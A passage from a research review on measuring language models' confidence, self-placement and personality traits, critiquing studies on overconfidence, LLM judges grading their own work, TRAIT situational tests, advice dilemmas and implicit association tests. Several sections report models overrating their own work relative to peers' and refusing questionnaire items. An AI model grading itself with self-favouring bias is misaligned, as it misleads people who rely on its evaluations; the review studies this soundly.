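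A model's estimate of the ability of people or other models could be better informed than its estimate of its own ability. Its training text may include published test results for people and older models, but will rarely include the model's own, because developers usually publish those after training.

### Confidence without a comparison

The baseline for the indirect methods is to ask the model directly about its own answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 reasoning questions from Wikidata facts, so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Five models, all since replaced, answered each question and stated the probability that their answer was right. The researchers also recruited people online to answer ten questions each from a subset of 2,000.

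| Respondent | Correct answers | Average confidence | Overestimation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 |
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 |

People overestimated themselves far less than models with similar accuracy did. This doesn't show that the models thought they were better than people, because that also depends on how well they expected people to score. People's scores may be hard for a model to predict. Across questions, the average confidence of people and of models correlated at only 0.08, so a model that assumed people struggle with the same questions it does would often be wrong.

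Whether a model overestimates or underestimates itself can also depend on how the researcher asks. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) showed models ten questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly, without having them answer. The models answered the same questions in a separate prompt. On a hard set of factual questions, GPT-4o got 36% right. It estimated 78% when it answered and estimated in the same prompt, but 25% when it only estimated.

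On nine sets of science questions, separating the two tasks reduced the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy from 23 to 13 points for GPT-4o and from 33 to 14 for Claude 3 Sonnet. (The paper attributes the larger improvement to GPT-4o because it swaps the two models' averages, as its figures for the nine sets show.) The estimates still varied less with difficulty than people's do. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet gave fairly similar estimates however well they did.

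### Estimating how a reference group would do

To study overplacement, Xu and colleagues told the same three models to answer the questions and estimate their score as an expert in the subject, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. All three models gave higher estimates as an expert and lower ones as a layperson, though their accuracy hardly changed between personas. GPT-4o and Llama 3 also gave lower estimates as a random person, while Claude 3 stayed close to its usual estimate.

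The paper reports "overplacement" for experts and "underplacement" for laypeople. These words are easy to misread, because the formula subtracts the model's error about itself from its error about the other person:

(estimate for other − accuracy of other) − (estimate for self − accuracy of self)

This score is Moore and Healy's overplacement with the sign reversed. In the earlier example, a model that overplaces itself by 15 scores (60 − 65) − (80 − 70) = −15. A positive score for the expert means that the model places the expert too high relative to itself, which Moore and Healy would call underplacement. A negative score for the layperson means that the model places itself too high relative to the layperson.

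Changing the sign isn't enough, because the "accuracy of other" in the formula is the model's own accuracy while playing the character. Suppose a model gets 7 out of 10 as itself and in every role, but predicts 7 as itself and 4 as a layperson. If we use the in-role score of 7 as the layperson's true score, the model overplaces itself by 3 under Moore and Healy's definition. If we instead use the score of real laypeople, and they get 3 right, the model's actual lead is 4 points. Its predicted lead is still 3, so it underplaces itself by 1.

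Playing a layperson is also a different task from judging one. A model in character may give a low number because the character ought to sound unsure, without considering what laypeople know. The models seem to have played the role only partly, since they lowered their confidence but answered as accurately as before. Personas that differed only in gender, race or age also changed Llama 3's and Claude 3's estimates much more than their accuracy.

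A cleaner version would give the model no persona, ask it how many of the ten questions a typical layperson would answer correctly, and then give the questions to laypeople. The human sample in Sun and colleagues' experiment could be used here, with its 66% as the true score. The researcher also has to describe the group precisely. "Most people" could mean adults in general or people who would volunteer for a chemistry quiz, and "other AI models" could mean anything from a three-billion-parameter model to the newest commercial one. If the model's estimate is for a weaker group than the one tested, the model will appear to overplace itself even if the estimate was right for that weaker group.

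### Choosing the question it is more likely to get right

When a model gives 95% confidence for nearly every answer, its stated confidence doesn't show which questions it can answer correctly. Asking which of two questions it is more likely to get right makes it distinguish between them. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) compares this relative confidence with absolute confidence, and cites earlier work by Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) that found relative confidence more reliable.

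Six models, from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral to GPT-4o and o1, answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. For absolute confidence, each model gave a number from 0 to 1 with its answer. For relative confidence, it compared pairs of questions, and the researchers turned its choices into scores with two rating systems. One was Elo, which chess players use. Each question is a player with a starting rating of 1,000, and it wins when the model prefers it. If questions *i* and *j* have ratings *S<sub>i</sub>* and *S<sub>j</sub>*, the expected chance that *i* wins is

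P(*i* wins) = 1/(1 + 10<sup>(*S<sub>j</sub>* − *S<sub>i</sub>*)/400</sup>)

An unexpected win should raise a rating more than an expected one. The study's formula also uses 400 to set the size of each adjustment, so one comparison between two new questions moves them to 1,200 and 800. Those ratings imply a 91% chance of the same choice next time, which is a high estimate to base on one answer.

The larger problem comes from the last step, in which the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and then compared the average with the model's accuracy. The pairwise choices only rank the questions by the model's confidence, so the average can't show how confident it is overall. Suppose one model answers 95% of the questions correctly and another 30%, and each ranks the questions perfectly by how hard they are for it. If the ratings are spread evenly, both models average about 50% relative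 confidence. The strong model then looks underconfident by 45 points and the weak one overconfident by 20, even though both rankings are correct. Personality tests scored by counting forced choices have a similar fixed total across traits.

In the study, weaker models appeared to overestimate their performance, and the best ones appeared underconfident on the relative measure but not on the absolute one. This scoring would produce the same pattern by itself. The pattern could still be real, but a rescaled ranking can't show that it is.

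Pairwise choices can show how well a model predicts which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. Among pairs in which the model answers one question correctly and the other wrongly, a researcher could count how often it chose the question it got right. A model that could not predict this would score 50%, provided that each pair appears in both orders to cancel any preference for the question listed first. The result would not depend on whether the model tends to state high or low probabilities. It also would not measure overestimation or overplacement, because the model never estimates its own score or anyone else's.

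### Grading its own work beside that of others

A researcher can also ask a model to grade several pieces of work, one of them its own. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the Tianjin group that reworded questionnaire items) used this method with five models at the payments company Visa. Each model described merchants at five levels of risk, from very low to very high, and named three kinds of business for each level. Every model then graded all five sets of descriptions out of 10 for accuracy, quality, consistency, completeness and practical use. The prompt named the author of each set in one condition and called the authors "Expert 1" to "Expert 5" in the other. Twenty-six payments specialists also graded the texts without knowing which model had written them.

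The researchers mainly compared the grade a model gave itself with the average grade it received from the other four. This shows whether a model rates itself higher than its peers rate it, but a model that gives everybody high grades will also get a positive result. Readers can use the published tables to calculate overplacement, which removes that general leniency, by treating the specialists' grades as the true scores. Overplacement is the model's lead in the grades it gave minus its lead in the specialists' grades, where a lead is the model's grade minus the average for the other four.

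| Model | Own grade minus peers' grade | Own grade minus specialists' grade (overestimation) | Overplacement, authors named | Overplacement, authors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 | −0.01 | −0.35 | −0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.31 | +0.20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 | +0.79 | +0.41 | +0.43 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 | +1.03 | +0.46 | +0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 | +1.14 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

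On average, the models graded 0.46 points higher than the specialists. Grok 4 graded itself about a point higher than the specialists did, but it also overgraded the other models by more than half that amount.

The models' rankings were quite accurate. All five gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the highest grade, whether names were shown or hidden, and the specialists agreed. With names shown, GPT-5.1 placed itself second, as the specialists did. The other three placed themselves one rank higher than the specialists did: Gemini 2.5 Pro second instead of third, Grok 4 third instead of fourth, and Sonar fourth instead of fifth.

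Hiding the names narrowed the gap between every model's grade for itself and its peers' grade for it, by 26% on average. Overplacement did not shrink in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overplacement increased because, without the names, it lowered its own grade a little but lowered the others' grades more.

Each specialist average has a standard error of 0.13 to 0.17, so Claude's −0.05 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers describe ten independent grading runs, but the published prompt has the judge perform all ten runs itself and report their average. If a model did this within one reply, the runs were not independent, and the reported spread may be invented. Three of the 25 grades with names shown differ by 0.2 to 0.4 from the average of their five parts, although correcting them does not change any sign in the table.

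Even a model's true score depends on whether "ability" means writing a convincing description or identifying risky merchants. Wang and colleagues at Visa also compared the models' risk levels with four years of payment records. The correlations were 0.77 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini, 0.61 for Grok, 0.56 for GPT-5.1 and 0.49 for Sonar. By this measure, Gemini was right to place itself second, and the specialists were wrong about GPT-5.1. However, each correlation is based on only 15 kinds of business, so the order is weak evidence.

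A newer example shows that a model can grade its own answers strictly and still rank itself too high relative to others. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, both people and GPT-5.6 Sol graded answers from 17 models, including Sol itself.

| Graded model | Human grade | Sol's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.3% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.4% | 52.9% |
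| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9% | 56.0% |

Sol scored itself 3.9 points lower than the human graders did, but it scored Gemini 11.5 points lower and Claude 10.3 points lower than they did. It therefore overplaced itself by 7.6 points relative to Gemini and 6.4 points relative to Claude, although it still ranked Claude first.

### A taste for familiar text

A model can grade its own work highly without having a high opinion of its ability. It may prefer text similar to what it would write because such text seems clearer or more plausible to it. It could do this without recognising the author, which may be why the direction of every model's self-grading in the Visa study stayed the same when names were removed. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate a model's general grading standards from recognition of its own style.

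Evidence about related models also suggests that self-regard is not the only factor. *The LALA Benchmark* cites Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured answers from other models in their own families as well as their own, even after the researchers accounted for quality as judged by people. Models from the same developer may write alike, so a grader could favour a related model's text because it is familiar. If the grader can tell which model wrote the text, it could also favour it because of a preference for the developer.

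A model that makes an error when answering a question will probably make the same error when checking the answer, and so grade its own reply as correct. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave a better answer than other models in 66% of comparisons but judged that it had done so in 73%, an overplacement of 7 percentage points. The larger models in the study tended to stick to their own reasoning when it was wrong, even when shown a better answer, perhaps because they repeated the same faulty reasoning when judging.

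A researcher could separate these causes by varying the text and the label independently. If a model raises its grade for another model's work when that work is falsely labelled as its own, the label affects the grade. If it grades its own text higher whatever the label, familiarity or a shared mistake is more likely. Rewriting the text in a different style while keeping the content would help to distinguish those two. Asking the model to predict the specialists' grades before it sees any of the work avoids the problem, because the model has no text to prefer.

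### Claims of a Dunning-Kruger effect

Kruger and Dunning reported in 1999 that people with low ability overestimate themselves most, while the most able underestimate themselves. The human-confidence comparison, the code study and the merchant-risk study all report a similar pattern in models. Much of this pattern can arise even if weak and strong performers have equal self-knowledge.

Sun and colleagues found that average confidence was almost the same for four of the five models. Overestimation is confidence minus accuracy, so if confidence is constant, the least accurate model must overestimate itself most. If all five models had stated 93%, which is about their average, they would have overestimated themselves by 58, 30, 20, 30 and 32 points, in the order of the table. The real figures were 59, 30, 22, 23 and 33. The pattern shows that the models' confidence did not follow their ability,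 but it does not show that weak models are especially bad at judging themselves.

Regression to the mean adds to this when the test is short. If ten equally able models would each get 60% right in the long run and correctly say so, luck alone will typically spread their scores on a 25-question test from about 45% to 75%. The lowest scorer will then appear to overestimate itself by 15 points, and the highest to underestimate itself by 15. Sorting the models on half the questions and measuring overestimation on the other half removes this effect. It doesn't remove the tendency that Moore and Healy describe, in which sensible but uncertain respondents keep their estimates near their prior expectation, and so overestimate low scores and underestimate high ones on any test.

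Sun and colleagues base their own claim on a different statistic, the slope of accuracy against confidence. When GPT-4o's confidence fell by 10 points, its accuracy fell by about 26, while people's fell by about 5. Sun and colleagues interpret the steeper slope as a stronger Dunning-Kruger effect, and so conclude that the effect is strongest in the more advanced models. But the slope also depends on how much of the confidence scale a respondent uses. Suppose a model knew its chances of being right exactly, but reported chances of 50% to 100% as confidence of 90% to 100%. Its stated confidence would be misleading despite its perfect self-knowledge, and its slope would be 5, steeper than any in the study.

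*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* reports a correlation of +0.775 between overestimation and true performance. This is the wrong sign for its claim, because it means that overestimation is greater where performance is better. The study defines overestimation as absolute confidence minus relative confidence, so the measure doesn't include accuracy. The paper also gives the same correlations and p-values for the 37 languages as for the six models. A p-value of 1.8 × 10<sup>−8</sup> is possible with 37 data points, but with six, a correlation of 0.775 would give a p-value of about 0.07. The paper acknowledges that the effect may be purely statistical.

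In the merchant-risk study, the two models that the specialists rated highest overestimated themselves least, which fits the Dunning-Kruger claim that weaker models overestimate themselves more. But Sonar, which the specialists rated lowest, overestimated itself less than Gemini and Grok did. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* reports the opposite of a Dunning-Kruger pattern, with stronger models overestimating how often they beat others and weaker models underestimating it, often preferring another model's reasoning when their own answer was correct.

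A better test would be whether weaker models are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, regardless of the level of confidence they state. Sun and colleagues' published regressions allow a rough check. Confidence explained 7–8% of the variation in whether an answer was correct for GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1, but only 1% for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2, the two least accurate models. This modestly supports the idea that weak models are worse at identifying their own mistakes, and is evidence against the conclusion that the advanced models have the stronger effect.

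## Asking for choices in concrete situations

To measure a trait, researchers can give the model decisions to make and count how often its choices express the trait. The choices are not scored as right or wrong, as they would be in a test of ability. Psychologists call this a situational judgement test. Each item describes a short scenario and offers courses of action that people with more or less of the trait would tend to choose. Models rarely refuse to answer these items, and their choices often differ from their self-reports. However, many items ask for advice, and good advice can go against the trait the item is supposed to measure.

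### Doing, advising and predicting

For example, the statement "I put other people's needs before my own" expresses empathy. In a matching situation, a flatmate whose partner has just left her wants to talk all night. A researcher can ask three questions about this situation.

| Question | Example | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| What would the model do? | "Your flatmate wants to talk all night. Do you stay up or go to bed?" | An imagined self, since the model has no flatmate and does not sleep |
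| What should the user do? | "My flatmate wants to talk all night. Should I stay up or go to bed?" | The model's recommendation to this user |
| How probable is a particular reply? | The researcher supplies "I'd stay up with her" and calculates its probability | How likely the model is to produce those words at that point |

In each of these cases, a model that picks "stay up" has only made a statement about an imagined night. Advice comes closest to real behaviour, because giving advice is part of what an assistant does, but it still differs from a task in which the model itself has to act.

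If the model chooses between options, its score is usually the share of situations in which it picks one that expresses the trait. A model that favours staying up in 12 of 20 situations scores 60%. Researchers can also use the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the options have letters, they can compare the probabilities of "A" and "B". To score a whole reply, they add up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Comparing letters and scoring whole replies can give different results, because a model may pick an option from a list that it would never have written by itself.

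### From 71 statements to 8,000 situations

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, built a test called TRAIT from two questionnaires for people. One was the 44-item Big Five Inventory. The other has 27 items on the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4 did most of the writing, and one extraversion item developed as follows:

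1. The original statement was "I'm outgoing and sociable."
2. GPT-4 wrote more specific descriptions, such as a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones. The 71 statements became 1,600 descriptions.
3. For each description, the researchers drew 20 everyday events at random from a large database of commonsense knowledge. GPT-4 picked the five most relevant and wrote a situation for each. In this one, a user walks to clear their mind, finds that inviting friends makes the walk social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do.
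4. GPT-4 added four options. Two express high extraversion (keep the walks social, or invite a friend to a mindfulness class) and two express low extraversion (walk alone, or take up a quiet hobby).

Two psychology professionals judged whether options in a sample of 200 items showed a high or low level of the trait, and were right 97.5% of the time. The trait is therefore recognisable in the options, but this does not show that a model's choice depends on its own level of the trait.

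In the example, a user who wants to clear their mind asks for advice. A very sociable adviser might well recommend walking alone, which TRAIT counts as a sign of low extraversion. Lee and colleagues compared nine models, all since replaced. Those with assistant training averaged 32.8 out of 100 on extraversion, and those without it averaged 46.9. The training may have made the models less sociable, or it may have made them more responsive to what the user wants.

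To score an item, the researchers presented it twice with the high and low options in swapped positions, averaged each option's probability and counted the most probable option as the choice. Swapping the positions reduces the effect of any preference for a letter, but counting only the most probable option ignores how close the decision was. An option that wins narrowly with an average probability of 26% counts as much as one with 97%. With 1,000 items per trait, a score of 40% still has a standard error of only about 1.5 points. TRAIT can therefore detect small differences between models, though this precision does not establish what those differences mean.

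### Refusals and changed answers

Lee and colleagues compared TRAIT with four direct tests on eight models. One of these, a set of yes/no questions that Anthropic generated with a language model, has as many items as TRAIT. The table shows the Big Five results, so it leaves out the Dark Triad questionnaire. The last three columns give the share of answers that changed when the researchers altered the prompt, the order of the options or the wording of the item.

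| Test | Refused, free reply | Refused, multiple choice | Changed with prompt | Changed with option order | Changed with paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | 53.9% | 30.8% | 37.2% | 62.0% | 22.9% |
| IPIP-NEO (300 items) | 49.5% | 28.1% | 44.5% | 62.3% | 24.5% |
| Anthropic's yes/no test | 41.7% | 17.4% | 27.2% | 36.7% | 27.1% |
| TRAIT | 3.1% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 33.5% | 24.5% |

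TRAIT draws far fewer refusals than direct items, partly because it no longer asks about the model. When models refused direct items, they typically replied that an AI has no personal preferences or emotions, and a question about a user's walks gives them no reason to say so. Refusals also depended heavily on the prompt. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct refused 86% of Big Five Inventory items under one prompt and about 20% under another.

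TRAIT's advantage in reliability is smaller than it looks. The fairest comparison is with the yes/no test, because both tests reduce each answer to one of two levels. Averaged over the three kinds of change, 29.8% of answers changed on TRAIT and 30.3% on the yes/no test. TRAIT did clearly better on the Dark Triad, where 24.4% of its answers changed, compared with 35.5% on the yes/no test.

The five-step questionnaires are harder to compare, because a respondent who answers at random will change 80% of answers on a five-step scale but only 50% when the result is just high or low. Lee and colleagues say they compared levels of response to account fairly for chance, though their formulas compare the answers themselves. If they counted all five steps separately, paraphrasing changed answers at 29% of the random rate on the Big Five Inventory and 49% on TRAIT. For option order, the figures would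 be 78% and 67%.

Scores from the direct tests also differed from each other. GPT-4's narcissism was 55 out of 100 on the human questionnaire but 6 on the yes/no test, which is close to its score of about 8 on TRAIT. The gap between TRAIT and the questionnaire therefore may not mean that GPT-4's decisions contradict its self-description.

### How much the situation matters

Each of TRAIT's 1,600 descriptions has five situations, so Lee and colleagues could count how often a model chose the same level of the trait in all five. The last column below shows how often that would happen if each choice were independent and the model picked the high option at the average rate. These figures are approximate because the average scores come from nine models and the counts from eight.

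| Trait | Average score | Same level in all five situations | Expected from independent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 41% | 14% | 8% |
| Neuroticism | 29% | 19% | 18% |
| Agreeableness | 72% | 12% | 20% |
| Conscientiousness | 86% | 46% | 47% |
| Openness | 63% | 25% | 10% |

Only openness is well above the expected figure. Models look consistent on conscientiousness because they nearly always choose the conscientious option, and their choices across five situations from one description agree no more often than that rate alone would predict. Lee and colleagues consider such variation natural, since people also adapt to circumstances. But a score is an average over the situations GPT-4 happened to write, and another set written from the same 71 statements might give a different score.

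### Advice from 25 models

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, avoid some of the confusion between doing and advising by measuring advice. They took 260 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, dropped those that could not become advice, such as one about sweating when anxious, and rewrote the remaining 155 as general recommendations. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation to do so.

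The rewritten statement makes clear that the user, rather than the model, should take the other person's perspective. Without the rewriting, if a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam, a model that puts itself in someone else's shoes could take either the friend's side or the user's.

Gemini 3 wrote 16 situations for each statement, each with one action that supports the statement and one that opposes it. Three people checked every situation, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three accepted. Ten other people then judged which action was preferable. Each of 25 models answered every situation 20 times in its own words, and Gemini 3 Flash classified the answers. A model's score is the share of its answers that recommend the action that expresses the trait.

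When at least eight of the ten raters agreed, even some leading models recommended the opposite in 15–20% of cases, and small models often did little better than chance. In one situation, a user had five minutes to buy a trip to Iceland and had not checked their savings or work schedule. All the raters preferred waiting, but Grok 4 recommended booking. These judgements are a baseline for advice and do not show how impulsive the raters would be with five minutes left. Most raters also lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

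When people were evenly divided, a single model still gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since one person asked the same question 20 times would probably repeat themselves too. A better comparison takes one answer from each of ten models from different families. Their average agreement never fell below 83%, whereas ten independent coin tosses would average about 62%.

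The models had to recommend exactly one action in at most two sentences. Without this instruction, most of them often replied that both options were possible. The scores therefore measure what a model recommends when the user insists on an answer, which may differ from its usual advice.

### When considerate advice means saying no

The user whose flatmate wants to talk all night might have to drive a school bus at six the next morning. Staying up is the empathetic option under the recommendation "people should put others' needs before their own". But a considerate model should tell the user to go to bed, because the user needs sleep and the children need an alert driver. It could also suggest talking the next evening, but a two-option item doesn't allow that answer.

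The model scores zero for empathy on this item. In a second version, the user has the next day off, so staying up does little harm. The table shows how three imaginary models would score on the two versions.

| Model | Bus at six | Day off | Empathy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always advises yielding | Stay up | Stay up | 100% |
| Considers everyone affected | Go to bed | Stay up | 50% |
| Never advises yielding | Go to bed | Go to bed | 0% |

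The item measures how often a model advises yielding to the other person, so a model that ignores the bus gets the highest score and the most considerate model gets the middle score.

Human judgements help to identify such items. If nine out of ten people say "go to bed", the situation probably has a right answer. For this reason, Taubenfeld and colleagues compare advice with self-report only in situations where fewer than 70% of people agreed. But people can be divided over a question that has a good answer. If four of the ten raters think mainly about the heartbroken flatmate and overlook the children, the bus item stays in the comparison, and the careful model still scores zero.

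Researchers could instead write pairs of situations that differ in one fact, as these two do, and check whether the model changes its advice in the same pairs where people change theirs. This would test the model's judgement about when to yield, which counting how often it yields cannot do.

### Does self-report predict advice?

Taubenfeld and colleagues asked each model to rate its agreement with the 155 recommendations and compared these ratings with its advice. All 25 models rated themselves below 4 on a seven-point scale of impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the situations. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not express it more in their advice, and the researchers conclude that self-report predicts advice poorly.

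The result for impulsiveness is weaker evidence than it seems, because 4 out of 7 and 50% are not equivalent. The share of impulsive recommendations depends on which dilemmas the test contains. The researchers kept only situations where 30–70% of human votes favoured the impulsive action, so people's overall share would also fall in that range. A model can also agree that people should think before acting and still recommend acting quickly in some hard cases, since a general rule allows exceptions.

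Comparing the models' rankings avoids the problem of the two scales, but it requires the models to differ. Their advice was so similar that even accurate self-ratings might not have predicted which models were more impulsive.

Comparisons within each model provide better evidence. Taubenfeld and colleagues checked whether a model that agreed more with one recommendation than with another also followed it more often in the matching situations. The relationship was inconsistent and sometimes negative. Similarity between models cannot explain this, but each statement had at most 16 situations, so a few with obvious answers could change its average considerably.

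### The probability of a whole reply

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, calculated how probable different responses were under eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, instead of asking the models to choose. The responses came from *Value Portrait*, the collection of messages and possible responses described earlier. The prompts told the model to respond naturally and, for dilemmas from advice columns and Reddit, to respond as if it were in the situation itself.

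The link between a response and a trait came from people. Forty-six people rated how similar each response was to their own thoughts, and also completed short questionnaires on values and the Big Five. If the similarity ratings correlated with a trait at 0.3 or more in either direction, the response counted towards that trait. A model's score for trait *c* is the average log-probability of the responses linked to it:

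score(*c*) = (1/*n<sub>c</sub>*) Σ log P(response | situation),

where *n<sub>c</sub>* is the number of those responses. Song and colleagues ranked the traits within each model and compared the order with the order from questionnaires. The table gives average rank correlations over the eight models.

| | Longer and shorter questionnaire | Response probabilities and longer questionnaire | Response probabilities and shorter questionnaire |
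|---|---|---|---|
| Ten values | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Big Five | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Questionnaire items for the same trait received similar ratings, and the trait explained about half of the variation between items. It explained no more of the variation in the response probabilities than random grouping would. Song and colleagues also asked models whether an item measured a given trait. The models did well on the questionnaires (average F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.84) and very poorly on the situations (about 0.10). The researchers infer that models recognise what a questionnaire measures and answer accordingly, and that the profiles need not reflect stable dispositions.

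A poor situational measure could produce much the same results. One reason is that every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability, and the formula does not correct for length. If each token had a probability of 0.2, 23 more tokens would lower the total by 37, which is the whole gap between Qwen2.5-72B's highest and lowest Big Five scores. As a check, Song and colleagues compared the five supplied responses with ten that each model had just written. For four of the eight models, in at least half of the situations, one of the supplied responses had a higher total probability than all ten of the model's own. The most likely explanation is that the supplied responses were shorter.

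Many of the links between responses and traits may also be accidental. With 46 raters, two unrelated measures will correlate at 0.3 or more in either direction about 4% of the time. Checking 520 responses against ten values and five traits involves 7,800 correlations, so chance alone could produce over 300 links. The collection has 284 responses linked to values and 227 linked to traits. If a large share of these links are accidental, that would explain why models cannot tell which trait a response is supposed to express. The formula as written also does not reverse the scoring for negative correlations, so a response that calm people preferred counts towards neuroticism.

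The same doubt applies to another experiment, in which Song and colleagues told models to answer as a persona, such as an elderly or a right-wing person. The questionnaire scores mostly moved in the same direction as real group differences in a European survey, but about three times as far. Response probabilities moved in no consistent direction. Stereotyped answers would explain the exaggerated questionnaire scores, but the probabilities may have shown no pattern simply because they were noisy.

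A standard formula shows how much a poor measure can hide:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the values questionnaires have a reliability of 0.74 and the response probabilities have a reliability of 0.2. Even if both measured the same values, they would correlate at only 0.38, not far above the observed 0.31 and 0.28. The 0.2 is an assumption, but the probabilities of responses linked to the same trait were no more similar than those of unrelated responses, as we would expect from an unreliable measure. Researchers could estimate the reliability by dividing the situations into two halves and comparing the profiles from each, after correcting for length and reversing the responses that count against a trait. If the halves agreed with each other but still disagreed with the questionnaires, noise would no longer be a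 good explanation for the gap.

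## Inferring traits from word associations and stories

Even a situational test shows the model what decision it faces. Association tests and story tasks reveal less, because the model only sorts words or invents a character, and the researcher infers a trait from the result. Psychologists have used such tests with people for decades and still disagree about what they measure. Using them with language models adds another difficulty, because many versions never mention the model.

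### From reaction times to word pairs

In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can with two keys. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), participants alternated between sorting people's names and sorting words from standard Dutch and Straattaal, a Dutch street language, using the same two keys for both. In one part, Straattaal shared a key with the names of people with a migration background, and in another part it shared a key with the other names. Someone who associates Straattaal with migration should be faster in the first part.

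The usual score is the difference between a participant's average response times for the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of that participant's times. If a participant averages 700 milliseconds with one pairing and 800 with the other, and the standard deviation is 200, the score is 0.5.

Psychologists disagree about what such a score means. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes two interpretations. The traditional one is that the test detects personal attitudes that people cannot or will not express. The other is that it detects which things a person has often encountered together, whether or not they approve of the association. Scores correlate only weakly with the attitudes people report, which fits both interpretations. Psychologists also disagree about how well scores predict discrimination.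 The second interpretation suits language models, which learn from the words that occur together in text, but it implies that a score may describe the training text more than anything particular to the model.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, replaced the reaction times with a prompt. The model receives a shuffled list of words, half about weddings and half about offices, for example, and writes either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is

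bias = (share of wedding words paired with Julia) + (share of office words paired with Ben) − 1

| Wedding words paired with Julia | Office words paired with Ben | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 1 |
| 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 0.29 |
| 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 |
| 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | −1 |

(The formula that Bai and colleagues print divides by the number of words each name received, which would give 0.35 in the second row. Their own worked example gives 0.29, and Apsel and Jones also divide by the number of words in each category.)

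In one answer, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" with five of seven sciences, which gives a score of 0.43. Assigning each of the 14 words by coin toss would often give a score of 0.3 or more in either direction, so Bai and colleagues averaged over many lists. They tested eight models, all since replaced, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found significant bias on 19. GPT-4 had shown almost no bias on standard tests. The two smallest models had the lowest scores, but a score near zero can mean either that a model lacks the association or that it assigns words at random.

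The researchers also found that the word scores predicted biased decisions better than an older method based on models' internal word representations. But some of the decisions closely resembled the word task. In one, the model described a Black and a White preschooler in a drawing competition, then suggested which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". Other decisions were more practical, such as which of two candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one.

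A gap between associations and self-report can also come from the scoring. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models complete the sentence "___ is good as ___ is bad" with two names from a mixed list, then rate how far they agreed with the completed stereotype. The models showed strong stereotypes in the first task and mild ones in the second. But a model with no stereotype could produce a similar gap. If it always picked one name from each group, in random order, it would complete the stereotype half the time, and if it answered "neutral" to every rating, it would score zero. Comparing the two scores would wrongly suggest a large hidden bias.

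### Associations about groups and about the self

When a model pairs "office" with "Ben", the result concerns how it associates words with men and women, not whether the model itself is organised or sociable. The method can elicit a self-description only if at least one of the labels refers to the model.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 label eight good words, such as "love" and "smart", and eight bad words, such as "war" and "dumb", with either their own name or a rival's. It found that the models strongly preferred themselves. The researchers excluded trials in which a model gave its own name to every word, usually with a note that it would be inappropriate to assign negative words to a competitor. Such a trial scores zero under the formula above, so excluding it can raise the average. If eight trials out of ten scored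 1 and the other two were excluded for this reason, the average would be 1.0 instead of 0.8.

A model may also favor its own name for reasons other than a preference for itself. Its training text may contain more praise for one product than for another, or its developer may have trained it to speak well of the company. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations from self-preference by telling GPT in its instructions that it is Claude, then checking which name it associates with positive words.

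*Beyond BFI* (2025) infers a model's general outlook from its associations with words that refer neither to the model nor to a social group. The model links each word with a positive or a negative pole, and its answers are combined into scores for optimism, pessimism and neutrality. The paper also tests whether these scores correlate with behaviour in a separate task, which is the right kind of check. But even a strong correlation could mean only that a model's positive or negative tone carries over from single words to longer texts. Optimism also involves an expectation about the future, which the word task does not measure.

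Researchers disagree about whether word pairing measures an attitude. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) treats it as behaviour and examines whether self-report can predict it.

### Twenty-four models sort words about altruism

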